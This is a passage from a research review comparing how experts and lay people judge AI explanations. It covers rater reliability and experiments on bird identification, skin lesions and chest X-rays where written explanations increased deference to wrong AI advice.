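They also describe the experts' attention to placement as a bias, which seems right only when the map's faithfulness score is low. If the score is close to 0, the map poorly reflects how the model works wherever it points, yet doctors still trusted models with well-placed maps 1.11 points more. But if the score is close to 1, a map that points to the wrong part of the lung is a strong reason to reject the model.

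### Different reasons for liking the same thing

The Merlin interviews by Kim and colleagues record why people liked or disliked each format, but contain no ratings to compare. Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes, the format with the matched boxes, as their favourite. They came from every level of bird knowledge: four of the seven who knew least, five of the six in the middle and five of the seven who knew most.

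The complaints were less evenly spread. Ten people, from all three levels, found the heat maps too coarse, and a common remark was that they just highlighted the bird. But the four people who found listed concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general all had medium or high knowledge of birds. One of them suggested birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". When Merlin called a marsh wren a house wren, one of the most knowledgeable participants pointed out that the heat map did not highlight the white eyebrow that separates the two species. A beginner could see that the map was vague but was unlikely to know that it should have highlighted the eyebrow.

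Some prototypes matched the bird's feet. "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet," said one participant with medium knowledge. A box around the feet can be easy to see and correctly placed but nearly useless for naming the bird. A fairly new birder and a very experienced one also found such prototypes uninteresting, which suggests that recognizing this problem doesn't require expertise.

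Knowledge of AI mattered separately from knowledge of birds. Three of the four people who found the numbers in the concept lists overwhelming knew little about AI, and one of those three was among the most knowledgeable about birds. These counts are only suggestive, because interviewees who didn't raise a complaint may still have agreed with it.

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) collected scores only from experts. Four people experienced in birding or bird photography ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling similar species apart. For each bird, they saw a heat map, a verbal explanation, a combination of the two (the researchers' method, CoReX) and an official description of the species. The combination and the official description ranked higher than the heat map or the verbal explanation alone.

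The birders ranked the official description highly even though it contains no information about the classifier. This suggests that they were judging how well each item separated the species, not how well it explained the model's decision. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether beginners would have chosen differently. It does show that experts can disagree considerably among themselves. Finzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds.

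### How much of the disagreement is noise

If experts barely agree with one another on how to rank blackbird explanations, lay people will seem to disagree with them whatever the lay people think. Any comparison between the groups therefore depends on how much the people within each group agree.

The relevant quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in a group's scores that would recur if a fresh panel of the same kind rated the same explanations. Each score is the sum of a stable part and noise. Write *X* for the experts' average score for an explanation and *Y* for the lay average:

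*X* = *T*<sub>X</sub> + noise, and *Y* = *T*<sub>Y</sub> + noise

If the noise in one group is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the stable parts, then *X* and *Y* vary together only as far as *T*<sub>X</sub> and *T*<sub>Y</sub> do. The noise does nothing for the covariance, but it makes both sets of scores more spread out, and the correlation shrinks because it divides the covariance by the spreads. With reliabilities *R*<sub>X</sub> and *R*<sub>Y</sub>, the result is:

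observed correlation = (correlation of the stable parts) × √(*R*<sub>X</sub> × *R*<sub>Y</sub>)

The correlation between the stable parts of the two groups' ratings can't be more than 1, so the observed correlation can't be more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the ceiling is √0.24, or about 0.49. Suppose a study with these reliabilities finds a correlation of 0.35 between experts and lay people. The estimated correlation between the stable parts is then 0.35 / 0.49, or about 0.71, so the observed correlation makes the disagreement look more serious than this estimate does.

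Larger panels raise the ceiling on the correlation between expert and lay ratings, because averaging reduces noise. The average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the reliability of one rater. If single raters in the two groups have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, panels of five have reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.88, and the ceiling becomes 0.82. An observed correlation can still exceed the ceiling by chance in a small sample, or because the two groups share some of their noise, for example if everyone saw the explanations in the same order and grew tired towards the end.

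Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of a reliability coefficient, but kappa can't be used directly in this formula. It measures how often two raters choose exactly the same category, corrected for chance. Suppose one rater gives four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their scores correlate perfectly, but kappa is −0.23 because they never choose the same number. Kappa counts a difference in level as disagreement, whereas a correlation ignores it. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem when applied to ratings.

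An intraclass correlation for consistency is a suitable input if it describes the same number of raters as the scores being compared. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated two answers to a health question, and the intraclass correlation for their average was 0.826. Applying the averaging formula in reverse gives only about 0.61 for a single physiotherapist.

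Low agreement among experts seems to be common. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) cites earlier work in which alpha ranged from −0.08 to 0.31 across groups of experts evaluating medical AI explanations. It also argues that experts agree more about which explanation is better than about how good each one is. If so, it would be fairer to compare experts and lay people by asking them to choose the better of two explanations than by asking them to score each one.

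### Recent comparisons

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare experts and lay people directly, and some that include both groups give them different tasks. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 lay people, but the clinicians diagnosed skin conditions while the lay people played blackjack. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), 13 non-experts and four domain experts rated explanations of task plans, but four experts are too few to establish much about whether the two groups differ in how highly they rate explanations or how they rank them.

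Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*. They had an AI model and two doctors each rewrite clinic reports in plain language. The raters were 64 people aged 65 to 91 without medical training, a sports scientist who worked in geriatric care, and a geriatrician. None knew who had written which version. The texts explained a patient's condition rather than an AI's answer, but the raters' task was similar.

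| Raters | Doctors' versions (4–20) | AI versions (4–20) |
|---|---|---|
| People without medical training | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Sports scientist | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Geriatrician | 14.5 | 13.9 |

Only the geriatrician rated the doctors' versions above the AI's overall, and the difference of 0.6 points isn't significant. It probably comes from the questionnaire. All the raters scored clarity and language, and on both the geriatrician slightly favoured the AI, as the lay raters did. But the experts also scored correctness and completeness, while the lay raters scored whether the content was appropriate and positive. Both experts found the doctors' versions more complete. The lay raters weren't asked about completeness, and would have needed to understand the original report to judge it.

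In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded the accuracy of AI answers to patients' questions. Lay people then read a selection without seeing the grades. On a five-point scale, these readers rated their own understanding at 4.53 for accurate answers and 4.56 for inaccurate ones. A wrong answer can be perfectly clear, so these ratings aren't in themselves a mistake. But other lay participants found the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors.

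When lay people choose the criteria, they tend to favour qualities they can judge. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that lay users asked to write criteria for AI output emphasised understandability, layout and format more than domain experts did, and requested bullet points, clear headings and plain language.

### Where the groups part

Experts do not consistently rate explanations higher or lower than lay people do, so no fixed correction would turn lay scores into expert ones. Medical experts found the skin-lesion pictures more helpful than other people did, and AI researchers gave higher scores than online workers, but neuroscientists gave good explanations lower scores when those explanations included an irrelevant remark.

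Experts and lay people tend to prefer the same explanations when the alternatives differ mainly in presentation, such as text against charts or exemplars against counter-exemplars. Their preferences differ when some of the alternatives have wrong content, as with a heat map on the wrong part of a lung or a wrong diagnosis with matching pictures. Lay ratings are therefore a reasonable substitute for expert ratings when choosing a clear format, but a poor one when looking for explanations with bad content. The evidence for this distinction is thin, since only Han and colleagues varied the content systematically, using 44 people and invented models.

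Even when experts and lay people rank explanations in the same order, they give different reasons, mostly because experts can say what is missing. Han and colleagues' butterfly lessons suggest that a little teaching can give lay people this knowledge when one visible marking is enough to identify the butterfly. Nobody in these studies tried to teach lay raters to make a diagnosis that depends on weighing several signs.

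## Medical image experiments that compare opinions with diagnoses

In experiments with medical images, researchers know the correct diagnoses, so they can compare people's opinions of an explanation with the diagnoses they make after seeing it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the journal version.

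### Moles and melanomas

The members of the public had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole. They had no medical background, but they began with a short lesson on the signs doctors look for, such as asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser. Then they judged 12 photographs with the help of an AI classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for every participant, the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

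Each participant saw one of four formats. The simplest gave only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation in bullet points. Some participants gave their own diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the classifier's, while others saw the classifier's diagnosis from the start.

A classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the visible reasons for that diagnosis. Its explanations could therefore describe the photograph accurately, but they could match the features the classifier had used only by chance. The heat maps and similar images did come from the classifier.

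The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had seen the AI's advice.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. With only two possible answers, anyone who changes their diagnosis after seeing a conflicting one from the AI switches to the AI's answer. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, written explanations raised agreement with the AI by 4.8 points when it was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, people became more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

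Written explanations still come out best in the last column, because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, their advantage over the bare diagnosis is:

advantage = 4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

When the AI is right in ten cases out of twelve, this is 2.9 points, as in the table. It falls to zero when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and rises toward 4.8 points as its accuracy nears 100%. A persuasive format therefore looks better on average accuracy when the AI is more accurate, even if its readers catch fewer of the remaining errors. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more or less accurate AI, but they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

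People were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time with the AI. Most of the improvement came from mistaking fewer harmless moles (nevi) for cancer. Accuracy on nevi rose by 11 points, but accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model hurts people's performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. This is partly because, if people are right 70% of the time alone, a correct AI can improve only the other 30% of their answers, while a wrong AI can spoil 70%. On that assumption, readers of written explanations made about 45% of the possible corrections and 30% of the possible errors, so they were not following the AI blindly. These shares are rough, since the photographs the AI got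 wrong may also have been harder for people.

The evidence that written explanations differ from other formats is weaker than it appears in the table. Compared with the bare diagnosis, neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant by itself. Only their combined effect, a wider gap between right and wrong advice, was significant (p = .03). Written explanations did not differ significantly from heat maps or similar images on either kind of advice. The figures appear to come only from participants who first answered on their own, because the others had no unaided answer for comparison.

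### Weak explanations and good ones

Three dermatologists scored every heat map, set of similar images and written explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for informativeness. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. The dermatologists' agreement was only fair to moderate, with kappas of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. Their disagreement adds noise to the scores, which weakens any measured relationship with them, including the one between expert and lay ratings. Explanation quality may therefore matter more than the results suggest.

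When the AI was right and the explanation was good, the format made little difference. When the AI was right but the explanation was weak, written explanations improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps and by 9.2 points more than similar images. Lay people apparently counted a poor heat map or unhelpful images against the AI, but not a poor written explanation, and this helped them only because the AI was right.

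Explanations that the dermatologists considered good could still mislead people. When the AI was wrong, people given good explanations did 12 points worse with written ones than with heat maps. Among weak explanations, the gap was 4.6 points and not significant.

A reasonable explanation can support a wrong diagnosis. One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not a melanoma. The classifier classified it as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V's explanations rarely contained invented signs but often relied on signs that were unclear or only partly present.

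The lesson at the start may have made such explanations more convincing, because it had just taught people to look for asymmetry. Han and colleagues' butterfly lessons made people more alert to misplaced heat maps, but people could identify those butterflies by a single marking. Moles are harder to judge, because a harmless one can have some of the warning signs of melanoma. A short lesson teaches people to recognise the signs, but probably not to weigh them against each other. Everyone in the experiment had the lesson, so the results can't show what difference it made.

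GPT-4V wrote each explanation in DHInsights in a single attempt, and nobody selected or edited them, so the paper is wrong to describe some as "intentionally low quality". This process made the weak explanations more realistic than the wrong ones that other researchers planted in bird-identification experiments. It also meant that weak and good explanations accompanied different photographs, so the effect of quality is hard to separate from the effect of the photograph.

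### Trust, deference and confidence

These experiments mainly measured what people did with the advice. Xu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the AI and to say whether the explanations were satisfying, helped them decide and showed how reliable the AI was. They used these answers mostly as control variables.

Lay people who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to be "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving no right answers on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Participants completed the questionnaires after making their diagnoses, so following the AI may have led lay people to report more trust, rather than the reverse. Among physicians, ratings of the explanations did not predict diagnostic accuracy.

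Lay people who reported experience with skin disease were about 7 points more confident than other lay people and more often deferential, but they were no more accurate.

The definition of deference is a weak point. Each lay participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, and someone who ignored the AI and guessed would miss both, and so be counted as deferential, a quarter of the time. Deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. The definition produces some of that difference in accuracy, though they may still be right. A person who ignores the AI and is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of missing both photographs, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time.

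When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with written explanations than with the other formats. Someone who misjudges a mole may be less likely to see a doctor if they are confident in their answer.

### Physicians and open diagnosis

The 153 physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Before the physicians saw its advice, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases.

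The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare diagnosis, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. Written explanations, the format that helped lay people most, therefore helped physicians least. But the 8.1-point difference between the bare diagnosis and written explanations was not significant (95% confidence interval: 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with written explanations).

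When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. Xu says there that experts can check what they read against what they know, whereas for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Xu's account fits Han and colleagues' results with doctors and students, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence for it.

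Accuracy of 11.5% has almost no room to fall, even when wrong advice misleads physicians. Suppose a physician's first idea is eczema, the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, and the patient has psoriasis. If the physician switches to Lyme disease, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy is unchanged because both answers are wrong. Most cases in which the AI was wrong were probably like this. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which the researchers could work out from what the physicians typed before and after seeing it.

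Xu and colleagues could not compare the public and the physicians directly because the two groups did different tasks, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

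This is some evidence that expertise protects people from following wrong AI suggestions, but the definition of deference again makes the result hard to interpret. On an open question, someone who knows little dermatology will rarely name the right disease when the AI has missed it, so a student could ignore every wrong suggestion, give a different wrong diagnosis each time, and still count as deferential.

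Written explanations may have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Among physicians who read them, those who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (r = .49). Without the AI, there was almost no such relationship (r = .08). Judging from the published p-value, the first correlation comes from only about 26 physicians, so it needs replication. If it holds up, the effect on physicians was the opposite of that on lay people, whose confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when they read written explanations and the AI was wrong.

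### Chest X-rays, with ratings beside accuracy

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues is more useful for judging ratings, because the same people rated the explanations and used them to make diagnoses. The 85 participants, most from the UK and Romania, ranged from medical students to radiologists in training, and all had passed a short test on reading chest X-rays.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's diagnosis alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI systems, but all four used the same classifier, which was right 70% of the time in each condition. For every X-ray, participants said whether the suggested finding was definitely, maybe or not present. They also rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. Few rating scales include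 such a direct question about diagnostic value.

At the end, participants ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Written explanations had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and heat maps at 3.11. Written explanations also scored highest on all five qualities in a final questionnaire, including trust, transparency and ease of understanding. Participants estimated that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the system with written explanations, though the two were equally accurate.

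Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps alone. Participants with written explanations alone agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

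The rankings only partly matched how safe the three explanation formats were. The combination did best on wrong advice, and more people ranked it first (40.0%) than any other format. But almost as many (38.9%) preferred written explanations alone, the riskiest format, and heat maps came last even though they were nearly as safe as the combination. A hospital that chose a system by popularity could easily have ended up with written explanations alone.

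Haste does not explain the errors, since participants spent longer on X-rays with explanations than on those without. They took about 43 seconds with a written explanation, 40 with a heat map and 36 with no explanation. They may have been checking the explanations against the X-rays, but they spent no longer on cases with factually poor explanations than on cases with good ones.

Kayser and colleagues registered a detailed study plan in advance, but they made many comparisons, and some of the effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The benefit of the combination when explanation quality matched the AI's correctness, described below, remained significant.

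### When a good explanation does harm

The radiologists scored explanations for factual correctness. When a diagnosis was right, they judged how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When a diagnosis was wrong, they judged how correctly the explanation pointed to findings that would be relevant if the diagnosis were right.

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score to get their four cases. The table gives one of their examples of each.

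| Case | AI | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | The AI suggests atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. The poor explanations help clinicians spot the error. |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | The AI finds aspiration, in which food or fluid has entered the lungs. Clinicians do worse with the poor explanations than with none. |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | The AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage, or bleeding into the air sacs. The good explanations lead clinicians to agree. |
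| Convincing | Right | Good | The AI finds pneumonia. Clinicians are very accurate, especially with the written explanation. |

Explanations should help in the revealing and convincing cases, where their quality matches the AI's correctness. In those cases, participants who saw both heat maps and written explanations were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only written explanations. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

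Participants were less sensitive to the quality of written explanations than to that of heat maps. When a correct diagnosis came with a poor explanation, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, because they accepted the text anyway. When a wrong diagnosis came with a good written explanation, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. Xu and colleagues' lay participants also followed weak text when the AI was right and good text when it was wrong.

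Improving explanations can therefore make a system less safe. If a developer made every explanation factually correct but left the diagnoses unchanged, the confusing cases would disappear, which is a gain, but every revealing case would become a misleading one.

How much this matters in a hospital depends on how common the four cases are there. The experiment can't measure that, because the researchers chose X-rays with a wide and even spread of explanation quality. In their original material, explanations for wrong diagnoses scored much lower than those for right ones, so misleading cases may be rarer in practice than in the experiment.

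### Ratings of single explanations

Participants' usefulness ratings after each X-ray are more informative than their final rankings. Written explanations scored highest regardless of whether participants were right or agreed with the AI. But in every format, participants rated explanations as more useful when they answered correctly. Kayser and colleagues conclude that perceived and actual usefulness are somewhat aligned.

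That pattern can arise even if people can't tell which advice is right, because they also rated explanations higher when they agreed with the AI. In an invented example, the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and someone agrees with 65% of its diagnoses at random, rating the explanation 5 after agreeing and 3 after disagreeing. This person's average rating is 4.6 when they are right and 3.9 when they are wrong, because agreeing with a mostly accurate AI usually gives the right answer. Kayser and colleagues' statistical model accounts for agreement, so this effect may not explain their result, but it could easily mislead anyone who compares raw averages.

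Heat maps gave the best sign that people can recognise a revealing explanation. When participants correctly rejected the AI's diagnosis, they rated heat maps as more useful the lower the radiologists had scored them. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest explains the diagnosis badly, but it can warn people that the diagnosis is wrong, and these participants valued that warning. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps, which looked silly whenever the model was wrong, would have worked the same way. Written explanations, alone or combined with heat maps, did not show this pattern.

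When participants wrongly agreed with the AI, they gave higher ratings to explanations that were more factually correct. These explanations had misled them, so a developer who trained a system on such ratings would reward it for supporting its mistakes with accurate facts.

### Explanations that helped clinicians

Other experiments have found that explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in a study that Kayser and colleagues cite, found that visual explanations helped physicians who weren't experts at the task diagnose chest X-rays. The paper's title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, limits the benefit to correct advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people also benefited from explanations of correct advice, but the same format hurt their performance the most when the advice was wrong.

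Explanations have also helped specialists, at least on average. Chanda and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists with an AI that gave only its diagnosis and with one that also explained it. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations.

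The average gain with explanations was 2.8 points, but 20 of the dermatologists performed worse with them, 22 performed the same and the other 34 performed better. The average also combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists got better at catching errors or just became more willing to follow a good AI.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Xu and colleagues cite it as a case in which explanations did not significantly improve the diagnoses. Accuracy did improve in the group's later study, but only slightly.

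### Why physicians seemed to resist in one study and not in the other

Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians resist wrong explanations, but Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations misled doctors and medical students. The difference could come from the task, the participants' expertise or the order in which they saw things.

The most convincing reason for the different results is the task. Kayser and colleagues' participants judged one suggested finding at a time, so accepting a wrong suggestion always counted as an error. Xu and colleagues' physicians had to name the disease themselves and were usually wrong before they saw the AI's advice, so following bad advice rarely lowered their scores.

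The two results may not conflict. When the advice was wrong, physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment did 1.5 points worse with written explanations than with heat maps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.8 points worse to 10.7 points better. The 6.2-point loss that Kayser and colleagues found in their X-ray experiment is well inside that range, so the dermatology experiment was too small to rule out the same harm.

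Expertise probably explains less, because primary care physicians are not dermatologists, so most participants in both experiments were not experts in the task. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that AI errors misled medical experts outside dermatology. The physicians did have more experience, with an average of six years in practice, while many of the X-ray participants were still students, and Xu and colleagues' comparison with medical students suggests that experience helps.

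The studies also differed in when they showed the AI's advice. Kayser and colleagues showed it together with the X-ray, so nobody committed to a diagnosis first. The physicians whose accuracy held steady in Xu and colleagues' main analysis had apparently typed their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more willing to stick with it.

Xu and colleagues tested whether order matters by showing some participants the AI's advice first. Columbia DBMI reports that this made physicians noticeably more likely to defer, but the statistics are less clear. Among physicians with written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment for other characteristics, the difference was 12 points and not significant (p = .15). Among lay people it was about 8 points, also not significant. The order did not affect final accuracy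 in either group. Asking people to commit to a diagnosis first may still be sensible, since it takes little effort, but these experiments don't establish that it works.

The evidence that written explanations lead lay people to follow wrong advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that physicians are immune to this effect. Giving physicians the same task as lay people, with two possible answers and plenty of room for accuracy to fall, would be a fairer test of whether their training protects them.

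## Bird and dog identification with right and wrong explanations

Lay raters have a better chance of judging explanations correctly for birds than for moles, because two similar bird species often differ in a definite mark that anyone can see once they know where to look. Computer scientists use the term "fine-grained recognition" for telling apart close relatives within a category, such as species of sparrow or breeds of dog.

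Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow are both small, brown and streaky, so the features a beginner notices first don't help tell them apart. Le Conte's sparrow has a yellow-orange eyebrow and chest, while the Savannah sparrow has a white throat and dark stripes on its chest. The explanation "brown, streaked wings" would correctly describe an obvious feature of either bird, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

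Researchers also know nearly all the right answers. The main bird experiments all use CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 labelled photographs of 200 species. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson, Farrell and colleagues (2015) checked popular collections, including this one, with bird experts and found that at least 4% of the labels were wrong. A good classifier disagrees with the official labels on about 15% of these photographs, so as many as a quarter of its apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels, and participants who accept the AI's correct answer in those cases are marked wrong.

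### Explanations that fit the wrong bird

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied the AI's answers and its explanations separately. They recruited 136 people through birding groups, conservation forums and an online research platform, and tested them on three easy birds, such as the downy woodpecker, and three hard ones, such as the female hooded warbler, which looks different from the male. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. These labels are loose, because the non-experts weren't complete beginners (the researchers looked for people with some knowledge of birds) and the experts qualified by their test scores rather than by any training.

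Each participant then identified 12 more birds. They named the species unaided, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and named the species again. For some participants the explanation was a sentence listing features such as a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. For others it was the three training photographs most similar to the bird, according to the model. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and in each set of six, three explanations were "correct" and three were "incorrect".

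Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species that the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong. "Matching" and "mismatched" are clearer terms here, because "correct" could also mean that the explanation fitted the bird in the photograph. In one mismatched case, the AI rightly identified a Nashville warbler but showed photographs of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. In another, it mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. Because these had no captions, they could have revealed the right answer only to someone who recognised the birds.

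Nobody rated the explanations. The researchers measured reliance with two rates:

- **Switching:** of the cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person adopted the AI's answer.
- **Keeping:** of the cases in which a person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to it.

In the regressions, matching explanations increased switching more among non-experts than among experts, for both photographs and sentences. The averages show this clearly only for photographs. Non-experts switched to right advice 26 percentage points more often with matching photographs than with mismatched ones, while experts did so 16 points more often. With matching sentences, non-experts switched only 3 points more often than with mismatched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

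Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiment in *Imperfections of XAI*. At one point they report the reverse, that non-experts followed right advice more often when the explanation was mismatched. This contradicts both the sign of the effect in their regression and their averages, which are identical to those in the first paper.

When given wrong advice, experts kept their right answers much more often than non-experts did, but non-experts had very few right answers to keep. The published accuracy figures work out to 46 of 636 birds named correctly by the 53 non-experts before they saw any advice. If half of those 46 cases came with wrong advice, the non-experts' rate of keeping right answers is based on about two dozen cases.

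The explanations also varied in tone. Some contained words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some contained "might be" or "appears to be", and some had neither. Tone had no detectable effect on whether participants switched or kept their answers. In the experiment with language models, hedged wording did lower people's confidence, but a confidence estimate can reflect a shift in opinion too small to change an answer. When asked about tone, 31 participants wanted the wording to match the AI's confidence, and one objected that assertive explanations had come with wrong identifications.

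### Team accuracy and the measure of deception

Experts working with the AI were more accurate than either the experts or the AI alone. The AI was right 50% of the time. Experts' accuracy rose from about 48% to 57% when the AI explained its answers with sentences, and from 46% to 55% when it used photographs. Non-experts improved far more, from 6% to 46% with sentences and from 8% to 43% with photographs, but they still scored below the 50% they would have reached by copying every AI answer.

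Explanations made the most difference to non-experts who saw photographs. Their final accuracy was 49% when the photographs matched the AI's answer and 37% when they didn't. The mismatched photographs presumably made them reject right answers. Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help them either, because they scored only if they could name the right species. The physicians who had to name a skin disease had the same problem. This kind of experiment can't show whether non-experts sensed that the AI was wrong.

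Morrison and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far explanations deceive people. It takes the change in each rate between mismatched and matching explanations, and combines the two as a distance:

*deception* = √((change in switching)² + (change in keeping)²)

For experts who saw photographs, matching explanations raised switching by 0.16 and lowered keeping by 0.28, for a combined effect of 0.32. When the AI was wrong, these experts kept their right answers 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match its answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the wrong species it had named.

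The formula is flawed because squaring removes the signs. If matching photographs had raised both rates, by 0.16 and 0.28, they would have helped experts accept right advice and resist wrong advice, but the measure would still be 0.32. It reflects how strongly explanations affect people but not whether the effect is harmful, so reporting the two changes separately is more informative.

The separate changes suggest that matching photographs made experts more willing to accept whatever the AI proposed. Participants may have responded simply to whether the three pictures looked alike, which takes no knowledge of birds. Matching explanations always showed three birds of one species, while mismatched ones often showed a mixture. One participant thought assertive wording suitable "when all of the reference pictures match up". Such similarity is a plausibility cue, but it was misleading in this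 experiment because sets showing a single species came more often with wrong answers. Mismatched photographs showed a mixture of species in 90% of cases when the AI was right but in only 40% when it was wrong.

The sentences had much less effect, with deception scores of 0.11 for experts and 0.06 for non-experts. They may have contained too little information. Morrison and colleagues note that many of the sentences would fit several species, possibly because the model learned from descriptions by crowd workers rather than birders. One participant complained that traits such as brown wings or a grey body "correspond to many birds".

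Spitzer and colleagues add that cognitive style may matter. People who preferred verbal information lost 12.5 points of accuracy when sentences were mismatched. Judging from the percentages, that group had only about 16 members, so the result is only preliminary. In the same analysis, whether an explanation matched had no significant overall effect on final accuracy.

### Judging the label instead of naming the bird

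Asking people whether the AI's label is right, yes or no, avoids much of this trouble because a beginner can get credit for spotting an error without knowing the true species.

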